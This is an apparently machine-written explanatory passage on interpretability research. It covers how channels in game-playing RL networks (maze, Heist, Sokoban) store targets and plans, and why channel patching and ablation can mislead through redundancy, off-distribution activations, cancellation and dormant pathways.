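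The researcher then deliberately changed the overall activation level. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the player went to the blue key first 93% of the time without intervention. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time. Because every channel received the same constant, the experiment shows that the overall level affects the choice of target, but not what any one channel contributes.

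Negative values seem to explain much of this. Within a channel, they tracked the parts of the maze that the player still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as the player collected each object. In one example, a channel's mean went from −12.6 at the start of the game to −0.8 near the end. When the researcher set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, the player went to the fourth arm every time. The player still avoided the zeroed arms when the researcher swapped the objects between arms. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect.

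These results complicate the claim that the level encodes which object is the target. The game has a fixed order, so the level also indicates how much of the game remains. The researcher suggests that raising all the activations might make the network respond as if the player had already collected the blue key, which would explain the switch to green. This doesn't explain why lowering them favours the red key, which the researcher is also unsure about.

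In another test, the researcher set one position in one channel to a range of values and recorded which object the player went to. Different ranges in the same channel sent the player to different objects. But most of the successful edits used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so they are weak evidence of how the network normally chooses a target. Setting the arms to zero is better evidence, because zero is within the normal range.

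If each channel mixed several object detectors in superposition, a sparse autoencoder might separate them. The researcher trained five autoencoders on each of the third and fourth layers, with four times as many entries as channels. The network played about as well with the autoencoders' reconstructions as with the original activations. But the entries behaved like the channels, and setting a single entry to different values could still redirect the player to several objects.

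The researcher concludes that the sharing is a real property of the network, not a case of polysemanticity. The result fits that view, because if objects differ mainly in how strongly they activate the same direction, an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a separate direction for each one. But the result would look the same if the autoencoder had failed to separate the objects. Training five autoencoders makes a chance failure unlikely, though all five could share the same bias.

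The network seems to have dedicated object channels near the input and shared ones later. In the first convolutional layer, five channels each identified blue keys with over 90% accuracy, another five identified red keys, and three identified the gem. Most of these results come from one saved version of one network, and the details of individual channels varied between versions.

### Channels that store a plan

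In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them back, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban and found that particular channels store future moves in particular directions.

Unlike the maze network, this one has a memory, because it carries its activations over from one move to the next. It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each. After inspecting all 96 channels, Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 20 as storing the movements of boxes and 10 as storing those of the player. Another 29 combined several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight showed where objects were, eight represented the next action, and 21 had no clear interpretation.

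A box-movement channel is active at the squares from which a box will move in the channel's direction. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, "down" channels are active at the first two squares on the route and "right" channels at the next two. The activations are often a square or two away from the objects they represent, so Taufeeque and colleagues had to correct for this offset to align the pattern with the board.

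They tested the path channels' role by erasing the values stored from the previous step and letting the network recompute them from the current image. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Doing it to 37 randomly selected path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels.

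To test the labels more directly, they edited channels to make the player take a different action from the one the network had chosen. They did the same with linear probes from earlier work, which are directions fitted to predict the player's or the boxes' future moves. The table gives the share of 10,000 moves in which each edit succeeded.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that represent the next action for the whole board | 99.7% |
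| Channels that represent the next action at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and player-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for player movement | 20.7% |

The high scores for the next-action channels are the least surprising, because these channels feed almost directly into the choice of action. Taufeeque and colleagues say the player-movement channels scored lower because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where the player was pushing one.

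The comparison with the probes bears on whether features align with single channels. The channels did much better than the probes for the player but only slightly better for boxes, where the margins of error overlap (86.3 ± 2.1 and 82.5 ± 2.5). Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. This is a good reason to prefer the channels to these probes, but the probes were fitted to predict moves, and a direction fitted to change moves might have done better than either.

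The labels also describe the channels only roughly. When Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the future moves, the predictions for box-movement channels had a correlation of 0.66 with the real values, which explains about 44% of the variance. The correlation was 0.51 for player-movement channels and 0.48 for channels that combine directions, not far above the 0.40 for channels with no label. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because a linear prediction can't capture plans that the network computes but later discards. Still, a channel can be used to steer the player even when much of its activity remains unexplained.

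Each direction has between three and six box-movement channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons why having several is useful. First, a 3-by-3 filter can pass information only one square further at each convolution, so having channels for the same direction in several layers lets a plan spread faster across the board. Second, some channels store moves for roughly the next 10 steps, and others store moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can hold the second push until the first is over.

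The pattern seems stable, at least for this design and game. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different starting weights and labelled their channels automatically by how well each predicted future moves. All four had channels for box and player movements, including short-term and long-term ones. In the original network, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

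### Why the three networks might differ

Whether a channel counts as dedicated depends partly on which feature one names. The maze and Sokoban networks seem to support the idea of dedicated channels, and the Heist network seems to count against it. But a Sokoban "down" channel is dedicated to a direction and shared by all the boxes, because it is active at any square from which a box will move down. The Heist channels are also shared by objects, but they still seem to carry locations. The maze had only one goal, so nobody could have found a channel shared by several. Channel 55 might have responded to a key as well if the network had ever had to collect keys.

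One possible explanation is that networks share a channel between things that later layers treat the same way. In Heist, finding the route to a key is the same problem as finding the route to a gem, and the player needs only one target at a time. Separate channels would mean learning the same navigation several times. In Sokoban, "down" and "right" lead to different actions, and plans for several boxes have to coexist on the same board, so mixing directions in one channel would cause confusion. The Heist study similarly suggests that networks with one goal and networks with several may represent them differently. This is conjecture, because none of the three studies varied only the number of goals.

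A shortage of channels might also lead to sharing. The Heist layer that the researcher studied most closely had 32 channels, compared with 128 in the maze layer. But each Sokoban layer also had 32, and many of its channels were dedicated to one direction, so width alone is unlikely to explain the sharing. Depth could also matter, because the Heist network had dedicated object channels in its first layer and shared ones later.

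The methods also differ. Only the maze study copied activations from donors, while the other two zeroed channels and set activations to values that the researchers chose. For a better comparison, researchers could train two networks of the same design, one on Heist levels with one kind of key and the other on levels with three, then patch single channels in every layer. Some donors would differ from the receiver only in where the key is, and others only in its colour. If the need to handle several targets causes the sharing, patches that change the colour should act through the same channels as patches that change the location, but only in the network trained with three kinds of key.

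## What a channel patch can and cannot prove

Patching is the most direct test of whether a network uses a channel, but a network can use a channel that isn't a detector for any single feature. To get from "the patch changed the decision" to "this channel is the detector for that feature", an experimenter has to assume all of the following:

1. The patched run reaches its decision in the way the network normally does.
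2. The difference that changed the decision concerned the feature, not something else that differed between the images.
3. The channel carries nothing else that affects the decision (selectivity).
4. The feature lies along this channel, not along a mixture of channels (alignment).
5. The network doesn't get the same feature from another channel (exclusivity).

A single patch establishes none of these. Further patches can test most of them, although the results are easy to misread.

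### Sufficient but not necessary

Suppose two channels both respond to dogs, and the network classifies an image as a dog if the score max(a₁, a₂) − 2 is positive. A photograph of a dog gives activations of (4, 4) and a score of 2, while one without a dog gives (1, 1) and a score of −1. Copying one channel from the second photograph into the first leaves the score at 2, because the other channel is still 4. Copying one channel in the opposite direction raises the score from −1 to 2, the same as the dog photograph's score.

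Each channel is therefore sufficient for the answer "dog", but neither is necessary. Someone who patched in only one direction would conclude either that the channel does nothing or that it fully determines the answer. Copying both channels changes the score in both directions, which shows that redundancy caused the null result. In the earlier filter, ReLU(a + b − 1), each channel is instead necessary but not sufficient.

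Zeroing one channel in the dog photograph also leaves the score at 2. The same channel therefore has a full effect when patched from a dog photograph into another photograph, but no effect when ablated in a dog photograph.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree even if the score is a simple sum. Written compactly, the model is

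s(x) = c(x) + Σ_i β_i α_i(x)

where α_i(x) is how strongly component i responds to input x, β_i is its fixed effect on the score, and c(x) covers everything else. Copying component i from donor A into receiver B changes the score by β_i(α_i(A) − α_i(B)). Removing it from B changes the score by −β_i α_i(B). A patch thus measures the difference between two inputs, while an ablation measures the level in one of them, and neither number limits the other.

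In the simplest version of Khemais's example, the score is α₁ + α₂. The donor has (1, 1), which scores 2, and the receiver has (−0.5, −0.5), which scores −1. Patching either component raises the receiver's score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Removing either component raises it only to −0.5, which doesn't. A channel can't be −0.5 after a ReLU, but the difference between patching and removal is even clearer there. If the channel is 0 in the receiver, zeroing it does nothing, while a patch can still bring in the donor's value.

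The proof assumes that removing one component leaves the contributions of the others unchanged, and that the score is linear in the sum of the contributions. These assumptions hold exactly for the last convolutional layer of a network that averages each channel and then takes a weighted sum. They generally fail for channels in earlier layers, because changing one also changes the outputs of later filters.

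Khemais also found that patching and ablation disagreed in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching one component moved the score slightly past the donor's (a median normalised effect of 1.043 over 20 pairs) and changed the answer in 85% of cases. Yet the network still answered 57% of inputs correctly after the weights feeding that component were ablated. Khemais attributes effects above 1 to redundancy, but the example doesn't support this, because with n equal components each patch closes only 1/n of the gap between receiver and donor. In an additive model, a patch overshoots only if the remaining differences between donor and receiver push the score the other way.

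### Activations that never occur together

A patched run combines one channel from the donor with all the others from the receiver, and the network may never have produced that combination. Suppose the normal activations of two channels fill a disc of radius r. If the donor lies at (r, 0) from the centre and the receiver at (0, r), copying the first channel gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that such swaps eventually produce a point outside the region of normal activations unless that region is a box aligned with the channels. A box would mean that the range of each channel doesn't depend on the others, which is unlikely when several channels respond to the same objects.

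Leaving the normal range matters if it activates later units that are otherwise silent. The same paper constructs an example with four units, h₁ to h₄, that feed three units in the next layer:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and the network answers "A" if it is positive. Each class has two normal inputs. The paper's intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B input. The last row of the table shows a case closer to channel patching, in which one unit's value is copied from another input.

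| Activations | h | u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus the average difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus the average difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
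| A, case 2, with h₁ from A, case 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2 |

Adding the average difference changes the classification of both B inputs to "A". But in case 1 the whole score comes from u₃, which is inactive for every normal input. The patch therefore works through a path that the network never uses on normal inputs, so its success doesn't show how the network recognises class A.

The paper supports this reading by moving the altered activations to the nearest mixture of normal class A activations, after which the answer is no longer "A". This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the activations for the two class A inputs, which the network never produces either and which also scores 0. u₃ is active in the altered run and in no normal run, which is better evidence.

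Copying a single unit can cause the same problem. In the last row, the donor and receiver both belong to class A and score 0.25 and 0.5, yet the patched score is 2, half of it from u₃. Someone might conclude from this that h₁ strongly supports class A. Copying the same h₁ into B, case 1, gives the activations of A, case 1, so this patch creates nothing unusual. Whether a patch is misleading in this way depends on the pair of inputs as well as the channel.

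Side effects can also stay hidden until something else changes. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, and a separate context signal, the altered B input is classified as "A" when the signal is below 0.75 and as "C" when it is above 0.75. No normal input is classified as "C" when the signal is below 1. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

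An unusual combination is a problem only if the unusual part can affect the decision through later weights. It also matters less for showing that a channel can influence the decision than for showing that the network normally uses it that way. In the maze experiment, for instance, donors with the cheese in the same place may have changed some decisions because the new values clashed with the other channels, not because the network normally uses other information in the patched channels.

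*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes a remedy for methods that learn which directions to patch, an extra training term called the counterfactual latent loss. For each patch, the experimenter averages the normal activations of inputs that have the properties the patched run should have. Training then adjusts the directions to bring the patched activations closer to that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term made patched activations more normal without reducing how often the model gave the predicted answer. On artificial data with ten classes, using this term instead of the usual objective reduced the distance between patched and normal activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of patches still produced the predicted answer. The learned directions also transferred better to classes left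 out of training.

But this remedy doesn't apply directly to a channel patch, which has no learned direction to adjust. The experimenter can instead choose donors that resemble the receiver more closely, and can check for later ReLUs that are active in the patched run but in no normal run. That check would have detected u₃. According to the paper, making patched activations more normal reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

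### Pathways that are normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related problem for patches along directions. In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only unit 3 passes the input on to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and unit 2 is connected to the output but is always 0.

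Suppose the receiver's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching unit 3 changes the output to 5, as it should, but so does patching along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The two runs differ by 4 on unit 1, and this second patch adds half of that difference to each of units 1 and 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has activated unit 2, which is 0 in every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

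They report the same effect in GPT-2, an early language model. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They used an optimiser to find a direction in one of the model's feed-forward layers. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output of the next weights, patching along what remained reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

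This can't happen in the same way when someone patches a single channel. The misleading direction combines one unit that varies between inputs with another that affects the output, whereas a single channel has to do both. In the toy network, patching unit 1 gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching unit 2 replaces 0 with 0, so the output also stays at 1.

Patching a single channel can still mislead, either because of the route through a later unit such as u₃ or because of cancellation. To see how cancellation misleads, suppose channels a₁ and a₂ both equal x and the next layer computes a₁ − a₂, which is always 0 in normal runs. Copying only a₁ from an input with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the result to 4. This makes a₁ look important, although the difference carries no information about x in normal runs. Copying both channels would leave the result at 0 and expose the problem.

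Makelov and colleagues point out that their direction can also be seen as one of two parts that normally cancel. They doubt that strong features with almost exactly opposite effects are common, although other researchers have found language-model components that partly counteract each other. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, patching the whole layer gave a useful comparison because a residual connection carried information around the layer. In a convolutional network without residual connections, copying every channel in a layer always reproduces the donor's decision, so the experimenter has to copy a suspected group of channels instead.

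In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect the next layer, so even a good direction will usually include some of that variation. Their example is unit 3, which everyone agrees passes on the input. Its direction splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. By their calculation, patching along the second part changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, or 20% of the original effect, so unit 3 would fail the test meant to expose illusions.

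The 20% figure depends on leaving the second part at its length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and at that length the second part transfers the full change, so unit 3 passes the test. Wu and colleagues expected this rescaling to strengthen their case. But the misleading direction also passes, because the network has only one output, so the test can't distinguish it from unit 3 in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not for the reason they gave.

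Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. A percentage change in preference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right one of two options falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it halves but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial shift still matters when several components contribute to one answer. Most convincingly, they replaced the layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights can't contain a learned mechanism, so a strong effect along an optimised direction doesn't prove that there is one.

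### Why a patch may change nothing

A null result may mean that the channel is irrelevant, but it can also result from redundancy, as the maximum example shows. The redundant component may be in another layer, and it may become active only with the patch or ablation. Khemais cites the "Hydra effect" in language models, in which later layers compensate for an ablated attention layer.

A single-channel patch can also give a null result because the feature is spread over many channels. Suppose a feature raises each of ten channels from 0 to 1, and the score is their sum minus 5. The score is 5 with the feature and −5 without it. Copying one channel from the image with the feature into the image without it raises the score to −4, a normalised effect of 0.1. The answer changes only when the score rises above 0, which takes six copied channels, so patching the channels one at a time and counting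 changed answers would give ten null results.

Wu and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 when they looked for a direction that controls whether the model picks the first or the second name. In each attention head of one layer, the best direction they found changed the answer as predicted in 0% of cases. The rate was less than 20% for the two most important heads together and about 48% for the output of the whole attention block. They counted only predicted answers, so the heads that scored 0% could still have had partial effects.

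A patch can also have no effect because the channel has the same activations in both images. Comparing those activations takes no extra runs, so an experimenter should always do it before interpreting a null result. Even if the activations differ, the donor's value may be incompatible with the receiver's other activations, for example when an object is misaligned between the two images. Zhao gives this incompatibility as one reason why a failed patch doesn't prove that a channel is irrelevant.

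Patching increasingly large groups of channels can help distinguish redundancy from a feature spread across many channels. In the maximum example, patching to remove the dog leaves the score at 2 until both channels have changed, when it drops to −1. In the ten-channel example, each patched channel changes the score by 1. Choosing the groups is difficult because a layer with 128 channels has 8,128 possible pairs, before counting larger groups. It is reasonable to start with channels that respond to the same labelled objects as the tested channel, or channels from which it can be reconstructed.

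### What a successful patch leaves open

If patching a channel has a large effect without causing unusual activity in later layers, that is good evidence that the channel transferred information the decision depends on. It doesn't show that the channel carries only one feature. For example, one InceptionV1 channel responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Patching it from a photograph of a cat into one of an empty room might make the network more confident of "cat", and patching it from a photograph of a car might do the same for "car". Either experiment alone would look like evidence that the channel detects a single feature.

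Donors that share the proposed feature but differ in other ways test this better. However, they can reveal only properties that vary among them, and the maze always had the same kind of goal.

Wrong answers can also indicate what an intervention changed. In the lookup task, Khemais arranged some inputs so that skipping a required conversion of the query would give a particular wrong answer. After the ablation described above, 99.3% of answers were either correct or that wrong answer, so the ablation had disrupted the conversion but left the lookup intact. A channel experiment could use the same idea. Suppose a network reports an object's colour and shape, and the experimenter patches one channel from a red square into a blue circle. An answer of "red circle" would suggest that the channel carries colour, "blue square" shape, and "red square" both.

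Zhao considers the evidence for a mechanism strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. This is a useful standard for positive claims, but failing it doesn't refute a mechanism. In the maximum example, each channel detects dogs and can determine the answer, yet ablating either one leaves the behaviour intact.

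The table assumes that the experimenter has repeated each result on new pairs and compared it with suitable control channels.

| Result | What it supports | Test that would separate the remaining explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Patching in the feature changes the decision, but patching it out doesn't | The channel is sufficient for these images but not necessary | Patch out groups of channels to find duplicates |
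| Patching out the feature changes the decision, but patching it in doesn't | The channel is necessary for these images but not sufficient | Patch in groups to find what else the decision requires |
| Patching works in both directions | The decision depends on something the channel carries | Use pairs that differ in one property to identify it |
| The patch works, but later units become active that are silent in normal runs | The channel can affect the decision, perhaps by an abnormal route | Use donors closer to the receiver |
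| The channel has an effect alone but not when patched with a related channel | The two channels' effects cancel in normal runs | Check whether they also cancel on other inputs |
| No effect, and the channel's activations barely differ | Nothing about the channel's role | Choose a pair in which they differ |
| No effect, although the activations differ | The difference doesn't matter on its own in this context | Patch growing groups: a sudden change suggests redundancy, a steady one a spread-out feature |
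| Donors that share the feature also change the decision | The channel carries something besides the feature | Vary other properties one at a time, and check later units for abnormal activity |
| Only donors that differ in the feature change the decision | The channel is selective for the feature, as far as the decision and the tested images show | Patch along fitted directions to test alignment, and patch other channels to test exclusivity |
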